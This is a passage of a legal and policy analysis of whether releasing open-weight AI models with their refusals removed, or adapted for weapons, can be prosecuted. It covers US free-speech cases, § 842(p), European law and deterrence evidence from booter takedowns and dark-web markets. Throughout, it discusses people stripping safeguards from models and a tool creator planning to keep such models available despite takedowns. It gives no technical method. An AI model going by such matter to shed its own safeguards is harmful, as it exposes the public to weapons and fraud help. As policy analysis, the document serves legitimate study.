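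The court reasoned that programmers can explain things to one another in code, even object code. But the copy-protection law targeted the program's ability to unlock a DVD, which is not speech. The court therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, the test that *Junger* set for the encryption rules. That test also requires the government's interest to be unrelated to suppressing speech. A law that targets the content of speech usually faces strict scrutiny, which few laws survive because it requires a compelling interest and the least restrictive means of serving it.

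The litigation over 3D-printed guns is closer to the release of a dangerous model. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol with no serial number. In 2013 the State Department ordered it to take the files down under the munitions export rules. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to suspend that policy, but *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) notes that the majority expressly left open whether the files were speech. The federal government settled in 2018.

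New Jersey then made it a crime to distribute to an unlicensed person in the state digital instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the publisher wanted anyone to make one. A law against releasing dangerous modified models could likewise punish someone for publishing a file because of what people can make with it.

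Defense Distributed challenged the ban and lost in the Third Circuit federal appeals court on February 12, 2026. Defense Distributed's *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time* (2026) reprints the opinion, in which Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Anyone who claims its protection must show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the kind of code, who is communicating with whom, and how and why people use it. The company had not explained what its files conveyed and had turned down a chance to add the missing facts, so the court dismissed the case.

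The court never decided whether New Jersey's ban would survive if a company did show that its files were expressive, so the ruling was narrower than some of its supporters suggest. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier*, from a gun-control group, treats it as confirmation that states may restrict such files. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) observes that the ruling also improved technology companies' chances of protecting code that judges find expressive.

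Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review the case. According to the Court's docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), New Jersey at first chose not to respond, then filed its opposition on November 25 after the Court requested a response. The Court had not yet decided whether to hear the case. Even if it does, it may not reach the question about code, because Defense Distributed also asks in its *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) whether the case belonged in Texas or New Jersey.

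### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that model weights are generally not protected speech because, unlike source code, they mainly tell a machine what to do. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, who points out that handing someone a new padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that does not make every padlock speech.

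Rozenshtein allows for two exceptions. Somebody might publish weights as a protest, for instance against AI regulation, though the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny. A restriction might also stop people from using models at all, which could violate their rights. He thinks the second problem is minor because most users rely on closed models or models in the cloud.

That answer is less convincing for a law against removing safeguards, because the closed models refuse some lawful requests. If the government banned every model that would write a violent or explicit story, access to ChatGPT would be little help to a novelist who wanted to write one.

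Those who argue that the First Amendment protects AI therefore focus on what models write. *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) relies on a 2024 Supreme Court decision that treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as protected editorial judgment. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) criticises one of the first judges to consider whether a chatbot's words are speech, who was not persuaded that they were.

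People who think model outputs are protected speech disagree about whose speech they are. Salib (2024), who opposes protection, reports that Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson often attribute the outputs to the model's creators, while Cass Sunstein attributes them to users. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025) reject both views in *Intentionally Unintentional*, arguing that a model has no intentions, so its output is not speech and users have no right to receive it.

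A hobbyist who released a model after only removing its refusals would struggle to claim the stories it later generates as their own speech. But American courts sometimes let a defendant challenge a law on the ground that it restricts too much of other people's speech, so the hobbyist might be able to rely on the users' rights instead.

No court seems to have decided whether publishing model weights is speech. The Third Circuit's approach suggests that it usually is not, but could be when a researcher posts modified weights with an explanation of how refusals work so that colleagues can check the explanation. The researcher's position would be somewhat stronger in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, because the court in *Corley* presumed that code one programmer shares with another is protected.

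### Content or function?

*Corley* is an imperfect precedent for text models. It separated what a program does from what it expresses, which is easier when the program unlocks DVDs, since that is not speech, than when its function is to write. A law against publishing models that explain how to make nerve gas would define the offence by the subject of the text, which looks like a restriction on content. The government would answer that its concern is the nerve gas, not the explanation, and a court could reasonably accept either argument.

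Laws against malware are easier for the government to defend, because malicious code does its damage by running on a computer. The Third Circuit said that laws against distributing viruses or ransomware do not automatically violate the First Amendment. A model that writes malware is a step further from the damage, but its output is at least partly functional. This makes a law about hacking models easier to defend than one about weapons advice, although weapons advice could do far more harm. If a court applied strict scrutiny to a law about weapons advice, the danger of mass death would help the government.

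The evidence on added risk matters here too, because under either test the government has to show that its law would reduce the harm. That is difficult if hundreds of similar models remain online. This argument could still fail, since copies of DeCSS were all over the internet when the trial judge in *Corley* ordered the defendant to stop posting it.

### Speech that helps someone commit a crime

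The best-known limit on punishing dangerous speech comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader for a speech at a rally. The Court held that the government may punish advocacy of crime only if the speaker intends to bring about imminent lawless action and the speech is likely to do so. Uploading a model would almost never meet that test, because any crime would probably come weeks or years later.

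But *Brandenburg* concerns persuasion, and courts treat practical help differently. In 1993 a contract killer named James Perry murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland, following instructions from *Hit Man*, a murder manual published by Paladin Press. The victims' families sued the publisher, and in *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) the Fourth Circuit federal appeals court held that the First Amendment does not protect speech that amounts to aiding and abetting murder, even in a book sold to the public.

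*Rice* is a weaker precedent for prosecutors than it first appears. Paladin had conceded, for the purposes of its motion to end the case, that it intended to help criminals and knew that some would use the book. It was also a civil case that settled before trial. The court warned that the First Amendment may bar liability based only on knowledge or foresight that somebody could misuse information, which could protect a hobbyist who merely expects some misuse.

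The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *United States v. Hansen* (2023). Helaman Hansen made nearly $2 million by selling hundreds of immigrants a fake route to citizenship through adult adoption. He was convicted under a law against encouraging or inducing people to stay in the country illegally. Read literally, the law might cover a grandmother who tells her undocumented grandson that she hopes he will stay. Seven justices, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, upheld the law by reading it to cover only people who purposely solicit or facilitate a particular unlawful act. An offence that requires purposeful help is therefore fairly safe from a free-speech challenge, but it is much less clear how far a legislature can go with an offence that requires only knowledge.

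### Bomb-making instructions

Congress passed § 842(p) in 1999. It covers teaching, demonstrating or distributing information about making or using explosives, destructive devices and weapons of mass destruction, which include biological weapons. The maximum sentence is 20 years. There are two ways to commit the offence:

- The person intends that someone use the information for a federal crime of violence. The person does not need to know who will use it.
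- The person gives the information to somebody, knowing that this recipient intends to use it for such a crime.

A person who publishes to the whole world is liable only if they act with intent. Knowledge is enough only when it concerns a particular recipient. This gives some protection to chemistry textbook writers, who may well know that a few readers are dangerous.

Sherman Austin ran an anarchist website from his mother's house near Los Angeles. LA Weekly reports that by January 2002, when he was 18, the FBI had watched him and the website for nearly a year. The website included a protest guide with bomb-making instructions, which he denied writing, according to the legal news site Out-Law. CounterPunch's *The Strange and Tragic Case of Sherman Martin Austin* (2003) reports that he pleaded guilty under the intent part of § 842(p) and began a one-year prison sentence in September 2003.

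HITB's *Anarchist Web Site Lands Man in Jail* (2003) reports that Austin admitted posting links about bombs so that people could build and use them at demonstrations. The judge gave him more time than the prosecutor had recommended. Austin was convicted even though he denied writing the guide, so someone who reposts another person's weapons model with the same intent could also be guilty. But because he pleaded guilty, no jury tested the evidence of intent, and no appeals court ruled on whether the statute was constitutional as applied to a website.

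A later case shows that the law can punish someone for sharing bomb-making instructions even if nobody builds a bomb. Jarrett William Smith, a former soldier, sent explosives recipes to an undercover FBI agent in 2019 and admitted that he intended someone to use them. Bomb technicians judged the recipes viable. The Western Journal's *Satanist Ex-Soldier Gets 2 1/2 Years in Federal Jail* reports his sentence of two and a half years.

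Prosecutors could face two problems if they charged a releaser under this statute. First, they would have to persuade a court that weights are "information" about making a weapon, although the file contains no readable instructions and the model produces them only when somebody asks. They could compare the weights to an encrypted book, but a book's text is fixed, while a model may answer differently each time. Second, they would have to identify a federal crime of violence. In *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down part of the general federal definition of that term as too vague, so an indictment should name a crime that clearly qualifies.

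### Can a state punish a releaser who didn't know?

Minnesota's law against nudification tools has raised this question in court. It took effect on August 1, 2026, and forbids companies to let users make realistic images that show an identifiable person's intimate parts when the original photo did not. The state attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation (Kosseff, 2026, *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*). The penalty is civil, but Kosseff told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that it applies even if the company did not know about the image or tried to prevent it.

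Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block Minnesota's law barring "nudified" photos. Minnesota replied that any free-speech interest belonged to the users (the Minnesota Attorney General's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026)). On September 4 a federal judge refused to block the law because xAI had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide the First Amendment question (MLex, *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026)). On October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026)).

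Supreme Court cases suggest that a law restricting speech is vulnerable if it punishes people without fault. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Court overturned a bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book because the law did not require proof that he knew what was in it. The Court feared that booksellers would stock only what they had read. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), it held that a state must prove at least recklessness to punish someone for threats. A law on releasing models would be easier to defend if prosecutors had to prove that the defendant was reckless about the model's abilities, not only that the model had them. The British nudification offence, which relies on what a reasonable person would think, might not survive in the United States.

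### Vagueness and fair notice

A criminal law must tell people in advance what it forbids. An American court can strike down a law if ordinary people can't tell what it covers, or if it leaves police and prosecutors free to enforce it however they like.

Defense Distributed argued that "may be used" was too vague because one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. The Third Circuit disagreed, because the offence depends on whether the file can program a printer to make a gun, not on the skill of the person who has it. If the file's capability is hard to prove in a particular case, the reasonable-doubt standard protects the defendant.

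The same vagueness argument would be stronger against a law on AI models. Whether a model "can help" make a biological weapon depends on who is asking, what they already know, how they word their questions, and how an expert tests the answers. A releaser without a laboratory may be unable to find out before uploading the model. Words like "unsafe" or "uncensored" would be even vaguer, since developers disagree about what a model should refuse. The phrase "removed a model's refusals" is clearer, but it covers hobbyists as well as terrorists. Requiring intent reduces the problem, because a person who wants to help with an attack has little ground to complain that they didn't know the release was dangerous.

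### Article 10 in Europe

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but expressly allows restrictions. A restriction must have a clear basis in law, pursue a legitimate aim such as preventing crime, and be necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate.

European judges therefore focus less on whether a file is speech than on whether the punishment is justified. In *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v. Sweden* (2013), two founders of The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, challenged their convictions for helping users infringe copyright. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that Article 10 covered running the site. But it rejected their complaint as manifestly ill-founded, even though they had been sentenced to ten and eight months in prison. It gave Sweden wide discretion because the material was not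 political speech. A European court would probably treat publishing model weights the same way.

In *Jobe v. United Kingdom* (2011), the Strasbourg court also accepted Britain's offence of possessing information useful to a terrorist. It found the offence clear enough, partly because the accused can offer a reasonable excuse. If a new AI offence in an Act of Parliament appeared to violate the Convention, a British court would have to interpret the Act compatibly if possible. Otherwise, it could declare the Act incompatible but could not strike it down.

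### Which offences would probably survive

| Offence in the United States | Likely result | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Helping a particular crime, with the purpose that it succeed | Survives | Speech that carries out a crime has no protection |
| Publishing weapons help, intending violent use | Probably survives | *Rice*, and *Hansen* by analogy |
| Publishing a model adapted for mass-casualty weapons, knowing what it can do | Uncertain | Depends on whether weights are speech and how clearly the law defines the ability |
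| Publishing any model without refusals | Probably fails if weights or outputs are speech | Covers a great deal of lawful use |
| Liability for whatever users generate, without fault | Probably fails if outputs are speech | *Smith* and *Counterman* |
| Publishing weights without a government licence | Doubtful | Official permission before speaking is hard to justify |

Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court placed the burden of proof on the censor and required quick decisions and prompt judicial review. Most of these requirements do not apply to a law that punishes a release after it happens.

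Whether a state can punish offences involving image models depends on the images the models produce. The First Amendment does not protect sexual images of real children, and a law against models trained to make them is probably constitutional. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), however, the Supreme Court struck down a ban on computer-generated sexual images that involved no real child. Obscene images remain unprotected, but Tennessee's felony could be open to challenge if prosecutors used it against someone whose software produced only images of invented people.

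### The law applied to the three releases

The hobbyist has the best free-speech argument of the three. If a state made it a crime to publish a model that doesn't refuse requests, the hobbyist could argue that the model has lawful uses in research and fiction, and that the law would affect many readers and writers. Under the Third Circuit's test, the claim would be stronger if the hobbyist had also published notes on how the model's behaviour changed. A model file with only a one-line description might not count as speech. In Europe the hobbyist would probably have to argue that the punishment was disproportionate, and a prison sentence would be harder for the state to defend than a fine.

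The First Amendment would give the seller of the paid service little protection. It doesn't cover fraud, advertisements for illegal transactions, or advice given to help a customer carry out a theft. The seller could challenge a law that banned all uncensored chatbots, but prosecutors would not need such a law to charge the seller.

Section 842(p) fits the specialised model better than the offences in earlier sections because it requires neither an attack nor an identified recipient. The defence would call the note mere advocacy, which *Brandenburg* protects, but the releaser, like Austin, supplied the means as well as the encouragement. A note saying "so that someone can release this in a city" would express an intent that people commit a violent crime, whereas one saying "so that everyone has access to this knowledge" would not. Without a note, prosecutors would have to prove intent from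 the training data and the releaser's private messages, although the file would be just as dangerous.

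## Would prosecution deter releases?

An offence could survive every free-speech challenge and still do little to keep dangerous models off the internet if the threat of punishment does not deter people from releasing them. Nobody can measure this deterrent effect directly, because prosecutors do not appear to have charged anyone merely for publishing a modified text model. The nearest evidence comes from police action against people who supply other illegal things online.

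### Certainty and severity

Criminologists distinguish the certainty of punishment, the chance that the authorities catch and punish an offender, from its severity. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research, Nagin concluded that certainty matters more. Specifically, he thinks the chance of arrest deters people far more than the length of the sentence. The US National Institute of Justice's guide for policymakers, *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), is based on his earlier review and opens with the same point.

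Nagin relied on five studies of imprisonment. One found almost no drop in offending in Florida when people turn 18 and face adult penalties. In a national survey, young men who had reached the age at which the law treated them as adults thought jail for car theft was 5.2 percentage points more likely than before, but there was no convincing sign that they committed fewer crimes. Longer federal sentences for gun crimes in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect. Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20% lower than that of similar offenders, though the cost of the extra prison years probably outweighed the benefit. The strongest result came from an experiment in which the threat of a short but very likely stay in jail made people pay overdue court fines.

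None of these studies dealt with computer crime, and salaried programmers may be easier to deter than teenagers who steal cars. Nagin suggests that arrest deters partly through informal consequences, such as the reaction of family and the loss of social and economic standing, and a hobbyist with a long-standing username has more to lose in this way. He also thinks that lengthening sentences has diminishing returns. If so, raising the penalty for releasing a weapons model from nothing to two years would probably deter more people than raising it from two years to ten, provided that the police caught some offenders.

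### Attack-for-hire sites

A distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack floods a website or home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. Sites known as booters sell these attacks, often for $10 to $20 a month, to customers with little technical skill. Booters resemble a paid service that offers a dangerous modified AI model, since both let people commit crimes they couldn't commit on their own. Researchers can count DDoS attacks week by week.

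*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used decoy computers that attackers try to recruit into their attacks. It compared the number of attacks recorded after each police action with the number expected each week from the season and the long-term trend. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used similar methods and four sets of attack data to study a larger campaign that began in December 2022. The last two rows of the table come from the 2025 paper and the others from the 2019 paper.

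| Date | What happened | Change in attacks | Duration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2016 | The forum HackForums closed its section for booters | 30% fewer | 13 weeks |
| December 2017 | A British court sentenced a teenager over the booter vDOS | 24% fewer | 3 weeks |
| December 2017 to June 2018 | British police bought warning adverts | Growth stopped in the UK | About 7 months |
| April 2018 | Police seized one large site, Webstresser, and arrested its alleged administrators | 21% fewer | 3 weeks |
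| October 2018 | A US court gave one author of the attack software Mirai a further sentence | 40% fewer | 8 weeks |
| December 2018 | The FBI seized 15 site addresses and arrested three operators | 32% fewer | 10 weeks |
| December 2022 | Police seized 49 site addresses and arrested seven people | 20 to 40% fewer | Up to 6 weeks |
| May 2023 | Police seized 13 more addresses | No clear change | None |

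Court sentences had the least consistent effect. The effect of the Mirai sentences looks large, but it varied a lot between countries, and other events may have disrupted the market in the same weeks. Arresting and sentencing key players had little lasting effect, which Collier (2021) attributes to the limits of national jurisdiction.

Seizing many sites at once worked better, but not for long. After the December 2022 raids, 23 of the 48 services never returned. The other 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours and most under nearly the same name. Some operators had prepared for seizures. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019) found that the operator of one site the FBI seized in 2018 had registered a new address six months earlier and left it unused. Three days after the seizure, the new address was among the million most visited in the world.

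The sites that came back after the 2022 raids drew 80 to 90% fewer visits than before, yet the number of attacks recovered. Vu and colleagues think customers found new services or other methods. They also warn that attacks often fall around Christmas, when the first raids took place, so the raids may have caused only part of the drop in attacks. All 11 services that police seized in May 2023 reappeared, half of them within two days.

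Cheap warnings worked surprisingly well. The UK's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on Google adverts telling people in Britain who searched for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing while attacks on American ones continued to rise, and growth in Britain resumed a few months after the adverts ended. Collier and colleagues think the adverts worked by correcting customers' common belief that the attacks did little harm and were more or less legal. The agency later set up fake booters that showed a warning to anyone who registered. Vu and colleagues found that by 2023, users of the largest hacking forum were much less likely to call such services legal and more likely to mention arrest.

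Warnings about prosecution work only if they are true. An advert telling hobbyists that it is a crime to publish a model with its refusals removed would be wrong in most countries. Police could use adverts to warn people who plan to sell fraud services or, in Britain once the offence is in force, to make models that generate child abuse images.

### Dark-web drug markets

Someone who releases a model under a pseudonym is more like a seller on a dark-web market than a booter operator. Dark-web markets are websites that people reach through anonymity software. Sellers there offer drugs under invented names and take payment in cryptocurrency.

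In November 2014, police in several countries closed three of the five largest drug cryptomarkets in Operation Onymous. Décary-Hétu and Giommoni, in *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets*, compared the 41 weeks before the operation with the 21 weeks after it. Prices barely changed. Of the dealers who had sold only on the closed markets, just 6% were selling on the surviving two within four weeks, and 8% within twelve, though these figures exclude anyone who returned under a new name. By the end of the 21 weeks, the number of active dealers had almost returned to its earlier peak.

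*The recovery of online drug markets following law enforcement and other disruptions* covers 39 markets. The number of sellers fell by 627 after Operation Onymous, a police operation, and by 910 after the largest market, Evolution, closed in 2015. Evolution closed because its operators disappeared with their customers' money, so the police did not cause the larger fall.

Closing dark web markets generally seems to drive out casual traders and leave the serious ones. In *Collective dynamics of dark web marketplaces*, ElBahrawy, Alessandretti and colleagues (2020) followed Bitcoin payments through 24 closures, some by police and some by the operators. Total trade recovered in nine days on average, and within three days in half the cases. The median user who moved to another market traded ten times as much as the median user who did not. More recently, European police shut down Archetyp, a market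 with over half a million active users according to Global Initiative's *An archetypal drug market*.

Arresting a seller may have a larger effect. *Shedding Light on the Dark* (2023) compares a market where police had arrested a major dealer, Silk Road 2, with two markets where they had not. On Silk Road 2, transactions per seller fell by 39% and the number of sellers by 56%, according to INFORMS's *Data Dampens Drug Trade on the Dark Web* (2023). Small sellers and those selling the most dangerous drugs reacted most. Sellers in countries beyond the prosecutors' reach also cut back, which suggests that an arrest can deter people who are unlikely to be arrested themselves. But these figures may overstate the effect, because sellers who moved from Silk Road 2 to one of the other two markets would have lowered its numbers and raised those of the markets it was compared with.

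A very severe sentence seems not to have deterred online drug dealing, and may have increased it. Ross Ulbricht, who founded the Silk Road drug market, was sentenced to life in prison in 2015 (President Trump pardoned him in January 2025). The judge said she wanted to warn anyone thinking of following him. Ladegaard (2018), in *We know where you are, what you are doing*, analysed ten months of daily trade on two other markets and found that it rose after both the conviction and the sentence. WIRED reported that international sales rose from $100,000 to $250,000 a day. Trade also rose after other periods of heavy press coverage, so the news may have attracted customers. A widely reported trial over a modified model could likewise increase interest in such models, since many people don't know they exist.

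### When the product is a file

Police can interrupt drug sellers and booters (services that sell denial-of-service attacks) because both have to keep operating. Model weights are closer to published software and pirated films, because copies remain after the publisher stops.

In August 2022, the US Treasury put the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash on its sanctions list, which made it illegal for Americans to use. Nobody could delete the program, but the companies around it complied, including the code-hosting platform GitHub, which took down the project's code. Use of the mixer fell sharply as law-abiding customers left. The North Korean hackers whom the Treasury most wanted to stop moved to a rival mixer, then returned to Tornado Cash in 2024 after police seized the rival. That year, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers by sanctioning programs that nobody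 could own or control, and the government lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Décary-Hétu found in 2014 that large international police operations against groups releasing pirated films and software did not significantly change the number of active groups or the number of files they released, according to his later article with Giommoni. This is discouraging for prosecutors because such groups have often worked more for status among their peers than for money, as many hobbyists who release modified AI models seem to.

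Laws against downloaders have had more effect, at least briefly. In April 2009, a Swedish law made it easier to identify file sharers. The economists Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang compared Sweden with Norway and Finland, and found that internet traffic fell by 16% and music sales rose by 36% in the first six months. Both effects then disappeared, probably because the authorities rarely enforced the law and Swedes realized that the risk of punishment was lower than they had expected.

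### How likely is an arrest?

Nagin treats the certainty of punishment as the product of several probabilities, such as those of arrest and conviction. For many people who release dangerous modified models, one of these is close to zero because the release is not a crime.

If releasing a model is a crime, a username gives less protection than people may assume. A hosting platform may hold an email address, connection records and payment details, and the police can ask a court for them. In one case Vu and colleagues mention, American investigators traced a booter operator through his account with a web security company, which led them to his Google account. People who commit minor computer crimes often take few precautions. Only about 2% of visits to the seized booter sites came through public proxies, which hide a visitor's IP address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor.

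Hobbyist releasers probably behave similarly. Someone who knowingly publishes a weapons model has a strong reason to do it over an untraceable connection, from a new account they never use again. Police who measured success by the number of arrests would therefore find it easiest to pursue the least dangerous releasers.

Investigators also have to link the file to the person who released it. An expert can often tell that one model descends from another by comparing their weights, because modest further training changes most of the numbers only slightly. This comparison does not show who made either model. Merging several models makes descent harder to trace, and a copy on another site lacks the original's upload history. Often the police cannot tell which model a criminal used, so they have no reason to look for the person who released it.

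The releaser may also live abroad. Extradition, the formal surrender of a suspect to another country, usually requires that the act be a serious crime in both countries. Russia and China do not extradite their own citizens, and Germany does so only in limited cases, mainly to other EU countries. De Gregorio (2025) notes in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that the EU's AI Act applies to any model available in the EU, wherever it comes from. However, applying the law to people abroad does not bring them to court.

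Collier and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their data. The Webstresser arrests had no significant effect in Russia, which they connect with Russia's approach to extradition. This evidence is weak because they counted attacks by the victim's country, not the attacker's, and they also estimated a significant 33% fall in Russia after the December 2018 raids.

Extradition requires the act to be a crime in both countries, so prosecutors have a reason to prefer old offences to new ones. Almost every country punishes fraud, so an American request for the seller of the paid service has a good chance of succeeding if it describes help with thefts. If Congress made it a crime to publish a weapons model, a request based on that offence alone could fail in any country without a similar law. International agreement on a narrow offence might therefore deter more releases than a long sentence in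 one country.

Prosecutors can also wait for a suspect to travel, as they did with Dmitry Sklyarov and Marcus Hutchins, whom the FBI arrested during visits to Las Vegas. This method only works on people who do not think they are wanted or do not think they have done anything wrong.

### An expected penalty of half a day

Releasers would have little to fear from prosecution if convictions were rare. For example, if 10,000 people released modified models each year and courts convicted five of them, a releaser's chance of conviction would be 0.05%. If each person convicted served three years, releasers would face an average of about half a day in prison (0.05% of 1,095 days).

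These numbers are only illustrations. The 10a Labs survey found roughly 2,000 accounts that produced or repackaged models without safeguards, and with 2,000 releasers the average prison time per releaser rises to just under three days. Doubling the sentences to six years or convicting ten people instead of five would double that average, but if Nagin is right, the extra convictions would deter more people than the longer sentences.

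An average also doesn't show how the risk is distributed. Suppose that 50 of the 10,000 run paid services for criminals and that all five convictions fall on them. Each seller then has a one in ten chance of conviction and an expected term of about 110 days, while everyone else faces no risk. Prosecutors with few resources would do better to focus on such sellers and to say publicly that they are doing so.

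People go by what they have heard rather than making these calculations, which is why one arrest on Silk Road 2 could frighten sellers in other countries and why Swedish file sharers stopped for six months. Prosecutors can therefore deter people more than the real risk justifies, but the Swedish experience suggests that people eventually realize the risk is lower than they thought.

### One release is enough

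Cutting the number of modified models released by a third might protect nobody, because one good model is enough for everyone who wants it. DDoS attacks are different, since each attack that police prevent is one fewer for victims to suffer. For modified models, the chance that at least one capable person publishes is often more important than the number of releases.

The chance that at least one person releases the model depends on how many people can make it. If *n* people can, and each independently releases it with probability *p*, the chance is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table compares two groups under a weak threat of prosecution, where one capable person in ten would release the model, and a strong threat, where only one in fifty would.

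| People able to make the model | Each releases with probability 0.1 | Each releases with probability 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 99.5% | 64% |
| 5 | 41% | 10% |

Assume that 50 people are able to release a dangerous modified model and that each independently has a 10% chance of doing so. A threat of prosecution that deters four out of five would-be releasers still leaves a release more likely than not. To bring the chance of a release below 10%, the law would have to reduce each person's probability to about 1 in 475. With only five capable people, the same threat cuts the chance of a release from 41% to 10%.

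Thousands of people can remove refusals from a popular model, and the number of such models has grown so fast that no realistic rate of prosecution would keep them off the internet. Some of the people involved have also planned for enforcement. The creator of a popular removal tool told NPR, in an interview that Michigan Public published, that he is working to keep the tool available if platforms such as Hugging Face take down the models people make with it. He gives a political reason, arguing that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever. People who release models as a form of resistance may see prosecution as evidence that they are right.

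Prosecution could still make one common kind of model, the kind advertised for crime, less convenient to obtain. Of the disruptions that Collier and colleagues measured, the closure of the HackForums section had the longest effect. It deleted no attack software, but it removed the place where customers found and compared services. If large platforms refused to host models advertised for crime, casual criminals would have more trouble finding them, though determined ones would not.

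Far fewer people can add serious new biology skills to a model, at least for now, because doing so seems to take money and specialist data. If only a few people outside large companies can do it, a credible threat of prosecution might prevent a release. It might also only delay one, because computing is getting cheaper and better open models leave less work to do. A delay would still be useful if governments used the time to develop vaccines or screen orders for synthetic DNA.

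The formula assumes that people decide independently, but they hear the same news. If one arrest frightened all 50 at once, the chance of a release would be lower than the formula gives. The formula also assumes that a threat affects everyone equally, but some people are harder to deter. Small drug sellers reacted most to the Silk Road 2 arrest, and Vu and colleagues suspect that takedowns drive out only weakly committed operators. If one of the five capable people is a fanatic, frightening the other four will not help much.

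### Researchers are easier to deter

People with jobs, employers' lawyers and plans to travel are the most likely to obey a vague criminal law, and security researchers tend to have all three. Two of the tool offences deterred security researchers.

After Sklyarov's arrest in July 2001, the Dutch cryptographer Niels Ferguson said he had found a serious flaw in Intel's system for protecting digital video but would not publish it. He often travelled to the United States and feared prosecution under the copy-protection law. Withholding his work did not protect the system for long, because other researchers published an attack on it a few months later. Fred Cohen, an American specialist in digital evidence, removed his evidence-gathering software from his website, and the security expert Dug Song took down some of his material. The British programmer Alan Cox resigned from the committee of a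 conference in the United States and urged other programmers to stay away. A jury acquitted Sklyarov's employer in December 2002, after all of them had made these decisions.

Germany's hacking-tool offence had a similar effect in 2007. The developer of KisMAC, a program for finding wireless networks, stopped work on it and handed it over to people abroad, so the tool remained available. The security researcher Stefan Esser took down from his website the sample attacks he had written to demonstrate flaws in a widely used programming language. The Federal Constitutional Court read the offence narrowly two years later, which suggests that at least some of this caution was unnecessary.

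GitHub's removal of the Tornado Cash code caused similar trouble for Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University who used the code in teaching. Green put copies back online. The Treasury then confirmed that Americans could publish and discuss the code, and GitHub restored much of the project.

Nobody has measured how much research the laws prevented in total, but these individual cases suggest that research on how refusals work, or how easily people can remove them, is at risk. Researchers in this area often have to make modified models themselves, and others need the weights to check the results. A university lawyer who reads a new offence for publishing "unsafe" models would probably advise against releasing them, whatever a prosecutor might think of the case. A clear definition of the offence and a safe way to share weights with other researchers would protect this work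 more reliably than a promise that prosecutors will be sensible.

### What deterrence would mean for the three releases

The hobbyist is probably the easiest to deter. Someone who posts under a long-standing name and asks users to obey the law would very likely respond to a warning letter, and platform rules alone might be enough. But hundreds of similar models would remain, so the fraudster would lose almost nothing, while people who want the model for research or fiction would have one fewer to choose from. Prosecuting the hobbyist would also be a poor use of one of the five convictions a year.

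The seller of the paid service most resembles the booter operators, and police could expect similar results. Seizing the server would stop the service at once and might disrupt customers for a few weeks. The seller could then rent another server and load the same weights unless police also made an arrest. An arrest would be more effective as part of a wider action against several services and the forums where they advertise, with warnings to the customers named in the records. Police would have to repeat this every few months. Each action would have only a temporary effect, but it would interrupt thieves' access to the service and reduce thefts during those weeks.

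Deterrence matters most for the specialised model, where it is also hardest to judge. Few people can make a model that really helps with a biological weapon, so deterring one of them could prevent the release. But the person in the example wants an attack, hides behind an anonymous account and has probably accepted the risk of a long sentence. The threat of prosecution is more likely to deter people around such a person, such as a colleague asked to supply data or check the model's answers. Those people have careers to lose, may not want an attack, and would be easier for the police to identify. The threat would have to work before the upload, because a later arrest would not recall the copies.

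## Drafting an offence and testing it

A prosecutor who charged the releaser of the specialised model under § 842(p) would probably be the first to ask a court to treat model weights as information about a weapon. The charge would fail if the releaser had left no note and investigators could not prove that the releaser wanted violence. A legislature could write an offence that avoids both problems, but it would have to decide who else the offence should cover.

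### The case for a new offence

Existing American law mostly acts late. In a biological weapons case, a prosecutor relying on accomplice liability might have to wait until people had died, and by then nobody could undo the release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". 10a Labs found 8,164 compressed copies in its survey, about 2.4 for each original model, and these stay online when an original is taken down.

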